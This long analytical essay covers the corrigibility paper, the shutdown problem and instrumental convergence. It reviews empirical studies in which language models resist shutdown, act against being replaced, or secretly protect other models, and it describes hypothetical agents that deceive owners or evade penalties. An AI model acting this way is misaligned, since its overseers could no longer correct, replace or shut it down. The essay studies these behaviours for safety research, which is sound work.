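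Goal preservation is the clearest of them. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them, in which case her new desires will certainly lead her to choose a. Gallow showed that she is more likely than not to keep them. The possible outcomes are that she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If her values for these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three require her to keep her desires, so the probability that she keeps them is two in three.

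Gallow found no such general bias toward survival. Agents with random desires do tend to prefer options that allow more choices later, but those options aren't always the safest. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same decision again. Most of her available plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will usually prefer to play.

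Two in three is far less than "almost all", and Gallow stressed that a bias toward an act doesn't make the act likely. But the part of the thesis that holds up best is the one Soares and colleagues relied on to argue that agents resist changes to their goals. Gallow connected it to their shutdown problem, noting that an agent which protects its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change them. Drawing a goal at random is also artificial, because developers train systems for particular tasks. Gallow granted that a system trained for a task might well be more likely to want to do that task than any of the other things it could want.

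In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenged goal preservation. They accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but denied that dropping the goal is irrational. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. Their argument may be right about what rationality demands in general, but it has less force against the agent in "Corrigibility", which by definition takes whichever action has the highest expected U, and giving up U is one of the actions it compares.

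### Agents with more than one goal

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objected mainly to the use of the shutdown problem in arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. Skeptics of those arguments often reply that someone could turn off a malfunctioning system, and writers on AI risk answer that agents would resist. Thorstad cited Soares and colleagues, Bostrom, and Omohundro as sources of the reasoning behind that answer, which he thought needed much stronger premises.

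Thorstad first objects that the reasoning considers one goal at a time. Staying in operation may help with a given goal, but agents can have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may count against resisting. A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

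Thorstad also objected to the step from resistance to catastrophe. He argued that resistance matters for existential risk only if an agent resists shutdown when its continued operation would be disastrous. Human extinction would frustrate many goals, so such an agent would have to place no value on human welfare or have other goals that outweigh it. He accepted that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but asked for reasons to expect misalignment this drastic, since a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned. He also doubted that advanced systems would follow instructions so literally that they killed people. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

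The GPT-4o exchange is weak support because it shows only that a model can answer a question correctly when the right answer is obvious. The agenda had already distinguished understanding what people want from being motivated by it. The point about many goals needs a longer reply.

In the formal argument, U is the agent's final ranking of outcomes after every goal has been weighted, so an agent with forty goals still has one U, and the inequality still holds for it. Thorstad's agents would have a U that includes a penalty for defying people, so they would resist only when the incentive to do so exceeded the penalty. If the parcel program loses 2,000 points for acting against its owner's known wishes and has 1,000 parcels left, it gains at most 1,800 by blocking the change, so it complies. With 10,000 parcels left, it stands to gain 18,000, so it blocks the change. Thorstad recognised this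 possibility, which he called "rapid swamping", and said that someone would have to argue that it will occur in real agents.

His demand for an argument is fair, but designers need to be able to correct the agent in case they got U wrong, and the weight on human wishes is part of U. A designer who could rely on that weight would already have solved much of the problem.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that if a goal requires an agent to operate for some length of time, shutting the agent down sooner reduces how fully the goal is achieved. This follows from the goal itself, so the argument doesn't depend on convergence or require a survey of possible goals. It covers most tasks that people would want to give an autonomous system, but it shows only that shutdown sets back that goal, which the agent's other goals may outweigh.

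Thorstad's objection about catastrophe hardly affects the argument in "Corrigibility". Soares and colleagues argued that a maximiser has an incentive to resist correction, whether leaving it uncorrected would cause a catastrophe or only minor losses. Concluding that catastrophe would follow requires additional premises. Tarsney, who defended part of the convergence thesis against Gallow and Thorstad, named several, including that developers can't be confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency away, and that a superhuman agent seeking power would be catastrophic for people. He was unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. Still, MIRI considered the problem urgent because of such stakes, so Thorstad's objection bears on how much the problem matters even if it doesn't refute the claim about incentives.

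### From ideal maximisers to language models

The strength of the incentive in real systems is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested language models for it since 2023. These models learn to predict text and are then trained to follow instructions and finish tasks. They mostly receive their goals in a prompt, and nobody has written a utility function into them.

Tests on the systems people build can show whether they act enough like maximisers for the reasoning about U and U∗ to apply to them. The tests can't prove or refute the reasoning itself, which holds for any agent that fits the definition. The rate at which a model resists shutdown is also hard to interpret on its own. A model that resists may be protecting its task, as the argument predicts, or it may have misunderstood what its user wanted. Compliance may mean that the model has no stable goal, or that it gives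 more weight to the instruction to stop than to the task. A sufficiently capable model might also comply because it expected to do better later. Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of the test at a time and comparing the results.

The earliest tests of this claim were questionnaires. According to the review of earlier work in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased their stated wish to avoid shutdown. The 2026 study made a small model choose between continuing and stopping in invented scenarios. The paper cautions that a choice to continue doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

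### Interrupted maths problems

In a Palisade Research study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had each of thirteen models work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

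According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% with a clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2% when the model was told that the instruction took priority over all others.

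Thorstad found the high rates unsurprising, since the models had been told to finish their task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt them. He accepted that the study gives some support to the claim that current systems can resist, but doubted that it supports anything about catastrophe, because nothing harmful was at stake, it was one study of one task, and the persistent resistance came mostly from Grok 4. That last point holds only for the runs with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time.

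Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that unclear instructions were the cause. In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a model as complying only if its very next action triggered the shutdown, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's. A model that saved its answers first was counted as failing, so their rates aren't comparable with the 88% to 95% above.

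| Condition | Immediate compliance, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task, no prior instruction | 7% |
| Model told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Model told that allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

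The last three conditions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team said that resistance might reappear in a modified test or a larger sample. The team also tested Palisade's clarified prompts, which worked less well than its own. This agrees with Palisade's report that clarification hadn't completely removed the effect.

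Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were trying to finish what they took to be their main job, and that the test gives little evidence of a wish to survive for its own sake. The strongest support for this is the condition in which the shutdown came after the task, because a model that valued its own operation would still have had a reason to resist. They also found that, in 89% of its failures in the condition with a prior warning, Gemini wondered in its reasoning whether getting past the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. One of the researchers compared its situation to an escape room, where a player would reasonably treat a sudden announcement as part of the game.

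Readers of the post objected that the team's explanation, meant to rule out instrumental convergence, actually described it. One commenter pointed out that an agent that resists shutdown in order to complete its task is reasoning as the theory predicts, since the theory doesn't require a separate desire to survive. On this view, the results with clearer prompts show only that the models currently give explicit instructions priority over the task.

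This objection is sound as a reading of Omohundro and of "Corrigibility", in which shutdown is bad for an agent only because of what it prevents. The team replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. A developer can limit a goal that comes from the prompt by adding instructions to the same prompt, which current models mostly obey, but a sentence in the prompt may not be enough if the model carries a goal of its own from one conversation to the next. The commenter answered that a system could work out the value of avoiding shutdown anew for each task, and the danger would be much the same. They disagreed about whether models will keep putting instructions ahead of their goals as they become better at long tasks, which a test on 2025 models can't settle.

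### Replacement without an unfinished task

Other experiments removed the unfinished task. One commenter on the DeepMind post cited a study by Anthropic researchers, Lynch and colleagues (2025), who placed models in a fictional company that was about to replace them. Most models acted against the company's plan even when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and said the replacement would have the same goals. An ideal maximiser with those goals would have had little reason to resist being replaced. Lynch and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or distrust of the set-up, but they suspected a mixture.

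Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured this bias without asking models about their motives. They gave each model the same software-upgrade decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor, and counted how often its role overrode the objective merits of the upgrade. Across 1,000 scenarios, this happened more than 40% of the time for most of the 23 models. The bias shrank when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model, which recalls Bostrom's remark that continuity of goals can matter more to software than the survival of one copy. But the models were only judging an imaginary upgrade, which is quite different from trying to prevent one.

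A group at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported several cases of models protecting other models from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) compared the result with a Google DeepMind finding that scheming for self-preservation nearly disappeared when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The Berkeley researcher Dawn Song told the magazine that her team's prompts had contained no such language. If so, a model's commitment to its assigned task doesn't explain the behaviour. Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously explain it either, unless the protected model was useful to the first model's goals.

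### ShutdownMod

These experiments all used invented situations, and models often recognise such situations as tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for turning any recorded piece of agent work into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the record off at some point, insert a request to stop, and see how a model responds when it has to continue from there. The records came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents.

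Biyani and colleagues' other innovation was to let the model request a check of a stop order's digital signature before deciding how to respond. An agent that obeys every order to stop is easy to sabotage, and Russell and LaVictoire had already noted that a corrigible robot must check who is giving the order. After the check, the model could stop, ask for a delay or refuse. Delaying, refusing and carrying on working all counted as non-compliance. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each source, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 trials. An earlier, smaller set of trials had no signature to check. They also hid false stop requests in files that the agent read during its work, where the right response is to carry on.

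| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no signature | Terminal-Bench, no signature | Stopped by a false request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 26 |
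| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 1 |

The percentages are rates of non-compliance. With a signature available, they are far lower than in the maths test, and four of the seven models stayed at or near 1% everywhere. Without signatures, much of the apparent resistance is probably caution about the source of the request. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench and obeyed only one of the false ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the false ones.

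Caution doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. These were fewer than 200 of 21,000 responses, but in each one the model didn't stop even though it had confirmed that its operator wanted it to. Responses that included a reason often put the task first or described it as nearly finished. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and Biyani and colleagues warned that a stated reason doesn't establish a motive.

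The wording of the request is a better clue. In one version, the model was told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the results. A model that resists in order to finish its work would then have nothing to gain by resisting, and this version produced the lowest rate of non-compliance from all three sources. The effect of timing was less consistent. Such a model has more reason to resist when it is close to finishing, because it is more likely to succeed, and on SWE-bench the rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a record to 1.2% near the end. But on Terminal-Bench it peaked in the middle and then fell.

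Biyani and colleagues also had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat transcripts, about the same as for transcripts of ordinary use, and 0.95 or more for the two benchmarks. The low SWE-chat rates are therefore harder to attribute to models behaving well because they suspected a test, at least if those models judge transcripts as the other two did.

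All the goals in these trials came from the assigned task, so the results don't cover goals that a model acquired in training, which are the kind of error that "Corrigibility" was about. The trials also measure only what an agent does after the request arrives. Soares and colleagues worried just as much about an agent that keeps its programmers from ever wanting to press the button, and such an agent would score as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues proposed giving agents some influence over whether and when the request is sent, and repeating the tests on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

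## What the paper asks of a corrigible agent

The definition of "corrigible" that Soares and colleagues gave covers more than obeying orders to stop. They applied the word to an agent that accepts or helps with outside correction of many kinds, "including at least the following":

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
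3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. It therefore creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

*Corrigibility* holds that every agent meant to have significant autonomy needs these properties, and that if a project, approach or methodology can't produce corrigible agents, that is reason enough to give it up.

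### What the list leaves open

The words "at least" make the list a minimum. Later in the paper the authors admitted that they weren't yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails, and the list has gaps. It doesn't forbid an agent to press its own shutdown button, so the authors included a rule against that among their five requirements for the shutdown problem. The list doesn't require useful work either, so a parcel program that ships nothing would meet it if the program reported broken buttons and let its owner edit it.

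Later writers have often used "corrigibility" more narrowly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases the definition as shutting down on request, having no incentive to prevent or seek shutdown, and building only corrigible successors. This version is closer to the formal requirements and doesn't list deception or repair separately. Thorstad focused on shutdown, limited the demand to particular circumstances, and didn't object to an agent that encourages its own shutdown when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe. A proof that an agent is corrigible may therefore cover much less than the 2015 list.

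*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible agent to an employee who ignores criticism and can avoid being fired by using legal technicalities or manipulating people. The comparison fits the rules about correction and deception well, but the rules about repair and successors require more, since an employee could accept dismissal without ever mentioning that the fire alarm is broken.

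It is hard to decide how strongly a corrigible agent should want its safety measures to work. Yudkowsky, in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, advised designers to first aim for an agent that leaves its safety measures alone. An agent that is eager for them to work might replace the off switch with one of its own design, or shut itself off "extra hard". But he made an exception for safety measures that consist of code. An agent that rewrites itself and is indifferent to that code will tend to leave it out of the next version, so it needs some reason to keep it. In a footnote, Soares and colleagues ruled out the opposite extreme, because an agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" would use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They left open how much effort would be right.

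### Leaving the agent unsure of its goal

*Corrigibility* rejects one easy way to make an agent listen to people, which is to leave it uncertain about what it should be doing. The paper gives an example, which it calls overly simplistic, of an agent that has to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and find out what satisfies them. Its programmers feel safe because they can tell it that they are dissatisfied if it does something alarming.

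Suppose the agent works out that giving people drugs would raise their satisfaction more than anything else it could do, but doesn't yet know whether opiates or stimulants work better. To use invented figures, say a person's satisfaction is 5 in ordinary life, 10 on the better drug and 6 on the other.

| What the agent does | Expected satisfaction per person |
|---|---|
| Lets the programmers turn it off | 5 |
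| Picks a drug at random | 8 |
| Finds out which drug works better, then gives it | 10 |

The agent gains 2 points by learning, so it will study people closely and drop opiates if the evidence suggests they don't produce satisfaction. This makes it look correctable to an observer, but stopping is still the worst of its options, even if the programmers are horrified. It takes their complaint as a sign that some people are currently dissatisfied, and by its own measure the remedy is to drug them too. The programmers meant that satisfaction was the wrong thing to maximise, but the agent can't count this as evidence because it is uncertain only about what produces satisfaction.

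The agent can revise its guess about its goal, since better guesses raise its score. But the reasoning about U and U∗ applies to the rule that turns evidence into guesses, so the agent has an incentive to protect that rule as it would protect U. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein made the same objection to "moral uncertainty" frameworks, in which an agent learns its values by observing and interacting with people.

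Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned the objection into a small game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing at the start what that reward is. In Carey's game, the reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which the machine doesn't know. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. In one game out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine takes the risky action to be worth 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the person tells it about θ changes its choice.

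In 5% of games, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50. Even if every other game gave the person the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Giving the machine the option to shut down doesn't help, because it treats an order to stop as further evidence about θ.

Uncertainty about which utility function is right does give an agent some reason to defer, at least for a while. An article on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, considers an agent that is unsure which of three utility functions is right but believes that people know. If the three are equally likely, and a plan made for one is worth nothing under the others, acting on a guess achieves a third of the best possible result on average. If people would achieve 60% by themselves, the agent does better by letting them turn it off than by guessing. But it does better still by staying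 on, learning from people which function is right, and then achieving 100%.

The article calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". Once the agent has learned what it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. An agent that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start. Designers could try to make people's behaviour uninformative so that the agent can't finish learning, but then it would have no reason to defer to them in the first place.

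Russell's group at Berkeley based its model of shutdown, the off-switch game, on goal uncertainty. He disputed the argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He thought the argument worked only if the designers' starting probabilities ruled out the true goal. Otherwise, the agent would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He also thought that if the agent ended up with a goal that was only very slightly wrong, people would probably still be much better off than they would be through their own efforts.

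Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops asking when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people currently know how to state to end up far from human values. The blog's author thought the disagreement was about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that could not be corrected.

For the purposes of the 2015 paper, Yudkowsky's argument is stronger. Russell's reply assumes that the designers got the starting probabilities at least roughly right, and the authors wanted corrigibility for cases where the designers had made a mistake. But Russell may have shown that good value learning would make corrigibility less important.

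Uncertainty also helps with a related problem. An agent that already has some values may try to influence how it learns others. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, reported a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions. But it addresses only manipulation of the learning process, and the programmers may still need to replace a faulty learning rule.

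### Penalties for deception

The other easy fix keeps the goal and subtracts points for each kind of misconduct, such as deceiving the programmers or blocking access to the shutdown button. The parcel program shows why the authors found this unsatisfactory. It earned 6,820 points by using the careful courier for the 100 parcels its owner watched and then returning to the fast one. Accepting the owner's change would have earned it 5,200.

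If the owner now subtracts 2,000 points for every false statement, the program can avoid the penalty by using the careful courier for 100 parcels and letting the owner draw the wrong conclusion. If the owner also penalises it for switching couriers after an inspection, it can pass the other 900 parcels to a contractor who uses the fast one. Each penalty blocks one way of misleading the owner, but the program can still gain 1,620 points by finding another. Soares and colleagues concluded that a penalty merely rewards the agent for finding exotic ways to influence its programmers' beliefs without meeting the definition of "deception".

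The drugging agent could go through the same process. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes an AI system that maximises happiness and plans to give people heroin. Its programmers subtract 100 points for that, and the system switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts planning research into a new one. After further penalties, it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to do so, and advertising the drug. It then goes back to doing helpful chores, and all seems well. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

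The story is invented, but something similar happened in a wargame. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed a fleet whose fuel tenders were warships, so that damaged ships could trade places with fresh ones from the rear. The rules allowed this, and the organisers changed them for 1982. According to an account quoted in the discussion of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet down.

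According to the wiki entry, this is likely to happen when the agent searches for whatever serves its goal among more options than anyone can list, and its designers can't define exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job. In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano agreed that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties looked doomed, but thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that way.

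Penalties look more promising if the agent can learn what they are for. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot whose owner forbids it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, hoping it will infer that it shouldn't break any vases. One commenter thought a single rebuke would be enough, as it is for a child. Thorstad similarly argued that modern systems learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if the case is new to it.

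This is a good reply to the complaint about wording, since a learned concept of deception covers many cases that nobody listed. But if misleading people would still help the agent achieve its goals, it has a reason to look for cases its concept covers badly, and the designers may not notice these gaps. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that training against examples of bad behaviour makes the behaviour disappear, but doesn't show whether it removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the tests.

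### Removing the incentive

The authors rejected both fixes because the agent would still have a reason to resist. They compared penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns the bread, where it would compete with the heating coil. An agent with an incentive to deceive spends computing power looking for a way to do it. The authors argued that running a search that would harm the programmers if it succeeded is already a mistake, even if the programmers believe it will fail. They therefore wanted to build a system that "never experiences such incentives in the first place".

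The principle doesn't rule out restraints. Another LessWrong article, on the "non-adversarial principle", compares them to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though they don't plan on a meltdown. Similarly, designers can keep an AI system off the internet while trying to build one that would do no harm if it got access.

Carey showed that hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order can raise the average payoff from below zero to 0.9. The person can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown, which yields 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it doesn't. But if the machine can take a path on which the person never gets the chance to order a shutdown, the faulty version takes it, and the average falls below zero again.

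Restraining an agent is not always worse than trying to remove its motive to resist, because that attempt may fail. Carey would rather depend on one small, verified shutdown module than on an error-free account of everything the system should value. Soares and colleagues were right that restraints are a poor foundation for controlling an agent that can search for ways around them. Their toaster example is less helpful for choosing between a simple restraint and a complicated attempt to remove the motive, when either might contain mistakes.

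Designers also need to remove the right incentive, which is the incentive to continue after being asked to stop. Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. He would rather eat it than not, but once he hears the request he would rather drop it. A corrigible parcel program can likewise prefer delivering parcels to stopping, as long as it prefers stopping once its owner has asked. These preferences aren't sufficient, though, because an agent that has them might still learn to avoid hearing the request, as the dog would if he learned to eat out of earshot.

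The toaster comparison also fits some designs badly. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, added a safety layer that counteracts a maximiser's incentive to resist changes to its goals. The layer resembles a refrigerating element, but if a term exactly cancels the difference in expected utility, the agent has nothing to gain by searching. A penalty cancels that difference only for the actions it covers. Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues later tested, also works by cancelling. Holtman's agents have an incentive to protect key parts of their safety layer, so they avoid the carelessness that worried Yudkowsky. The proofs apply to a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and Holtman warned that hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features.

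Nobody had met all of the paper's criteria in 2015, and *Human Control* (2023) reports that still no algorithm did. One improvement on utility indifference gave agents a reason not to build incorrigible subagents, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a strict ranking of separate utility functions, with deference to people, access to the off switch and truthfulness above the reward for the task. This ranking prevents a large enough task reward from outweighing deference, but it doesn't settle what counts as truthful.

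MIRI's own failures are some evidence that the standard is hard to meet. *Why corrigibility is hard and important* describes a concerted attempt by the institute, which brought in some smart people and talked to others who thought that specifying a corrigible mind in a toy environment was obviously "not that hard". The post recalls a passage that gives this experience as the real reason MIRI is so confident that the problem is difficult. The experience is reasonable grounds for pessimism about the approaches MIRI tried, but one group's failure to find a design doesn't prove that none exists.

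### An agent that understands it may be flawed

Soares and colleagues hoped for more than an agent without bad incentives. Ideally, they wrote, the agent would be a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed" and is in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations. They said they were not even close to formalising such an agent.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the aim as an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers think about it. The programmers consider it incomplete, suspect that they made mistakes in building it, and want it to ask before doing anything drastic. If a parcel program of this kind found a plan worth a million points, it would treat the high score as a reason to consult its owner.

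Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this behaviour. An agent that is unsure of its utility function averages over the possibilities and takes the action with the highest average utility. If it believes its programmers hold the answer, a sufficiently advanced agent might take them apart to learn everything they can tell it, then carry on without them. The programmers want it to allow for the possibility that its whole method of learning from them is wrong, and not to treat this as just another probability in the average.

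The LessWrong article on deference identifies a possible precedent in Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Similarly, a corrigible agent would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal, even after allowing for people's objections, would be wrong unless it concluded that it should shut down. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the traveller's problem, but the article suggests them only as an avenue for research.

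*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the aim to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that generally have the best results, even when breaking one seems better. Someone who fully trusts their own judgement has no reason to keep such a rule. The agent must therefore never become confident in certain parts of its reasoning, although it has to become confident about much else. This is easy to arrange in a toy model but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic general reasoner. In a later proposal, Max Harms left the feature out and made empowering people the agent's final goal. Harms considers this acceptable because people would still want the agent to stay corrigible, and the agent would respect that.

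The original idea is attractive because it might have a simple core. Describing everything people value would take enormous detail, but deferring to an outside force that may need to correct one's mistakes could be much the same whether humans or aliens had built the agent. If nobody can write the core down, though, developers would have to train it into a system, and it is hard to see how tests on a weaker system could show that it would survive in a stronger one. The Arbital entry therefore treats the idea as a second line of defence behind specific safeguards, such as a dependable suspend button. Soares and colleagues began their formal work with such a button.

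## The shutdown model and its five requirements

Soares and colleagues chose a shutdown button because stopping a system is a crude form of correction that raises the problems of corrigibility "in miniature". A button has only two states, whereas an agent's goals can be changed in countless ways. The researchers stressed that they didn't expect anyone to attach buttons to real agents by these methods. They wanted a model small enough to work out completely, so that they could learn how to remove an agent's incentives to deceive and manipulate.

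Programmers can easily write a routine that halts a simple machine when someone presses a button, but an agent that can edit its own code may delete the routine. As Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains, such an agent will keep the routine only if its goals favour stopping when the button is pressed. An agent with those goals would write the routine itself if its programmers had forgotten to. Soares and colleagues therefore looked for a solution in the agent's utility function.

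*Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) divides the task into two parts. The first is to write a utility function that really means "suspend yourself safely", and the second is to build an agent that adopts this function when the shutdown button is pressed, without an incentive to cause or prevent the press. Soares and colleagues assumed that the first part was solved and studied the second. According to Arbital, the second part is also the simplest case of building an agent that learns from observation what to value, because any such agent may gain by tampering with what it observes.

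### The three steps

The model has two actions with one observation between them.

1. The agent takes a first action, a1, from a finite set.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, from which it learns what they did.
3. The agent takes a final action, a2.

The utility function then gives a number to the whole sequence, U(a1, o, a2). In the parcel program, a1 might be the morning's work, o whether the owner presses the button at noon, and a2 whether the program sends the remaining parcels or stops in the afternoon.

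For each first action a1, the agent assigns a probability p(o ; a1) to each observation o. The model represents manipulation through these probabilities, because the first action can change the chance that the button is pressed. The model leaves out how the action does this, so lying to the owner, locking the office door and working so well that the owner is happy all appear as a lower probability of a press.

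For each first action and each observation, the agent finds the final action that gives the highest U. It then picks the first action with the highest average U, assuming that it will take those final actions.

U combines two utility functions. U_N, the function for normal work, is the programmers' "first stab" at their own goals. Soares and colleagues did not trust it because it might be flawed, which is why there is a button. U_S favours shutting down. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already had this function, and admitted that this was unrealistic. An agent running on one computer could save its state and cut the power, but an agent halfway through constructing a building is harder to stop. If it drops the controls of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days.

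A carelessly written U_S can also leave loopholes. Soares described one in a talk at Google, published by MIRI as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, using the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia*. The broom could suspend itself, as it must under its utility function, after starting a second program that keeps filling the cauldron. Yudkowsky mentioned the opposite problem, an agent that takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure it stays off.

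### The five requirements

The designers' problem is to combine U_N and U_S into the single function U that the agent maximises. Soares and colleagues listed five things that U must do at the least:

- **Requirement 1:** U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
- **Requirement 2:** U must not give the agent an incentive to prevent a press.
- **Requirement 3:** U must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
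- **Requirement 4:** U must give the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
- **Requirement 5:** Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

The requirements are difficult to meet together. An agent that sits idle until someone presses the button, and then switches off, could satisfy the first four. Requirement 5 rules out this agent, which nobody would want to build. An agent that maximises U_N satisfies Requirement 5 but will usually resist a press. The word "otherwise" in Requirement 5 is also vague. *Corrigibility* notes that Requirements 4 and 5 are in tension, since making subagents obey the button takes time and effort that could have gone into maximising U_N.

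The list is narrower than the authors' informal definition of corrigibility.

| Informal definition | Where the five requirements cover it |
|---|---|
| Tolerates attempts to turn it off | Requirements 1 and 2 |
| Tolerates attempts to alter it | Not covered |
| Does not manipulate or deceive its programmers | Requirements 2 and 3, where the button is concerned |
| Repairs broken safety measures or reports the fault | Not covered |
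| Keeps the programmers' control as it changes itself or builds new agents | Requirement 4, for shutdown only |

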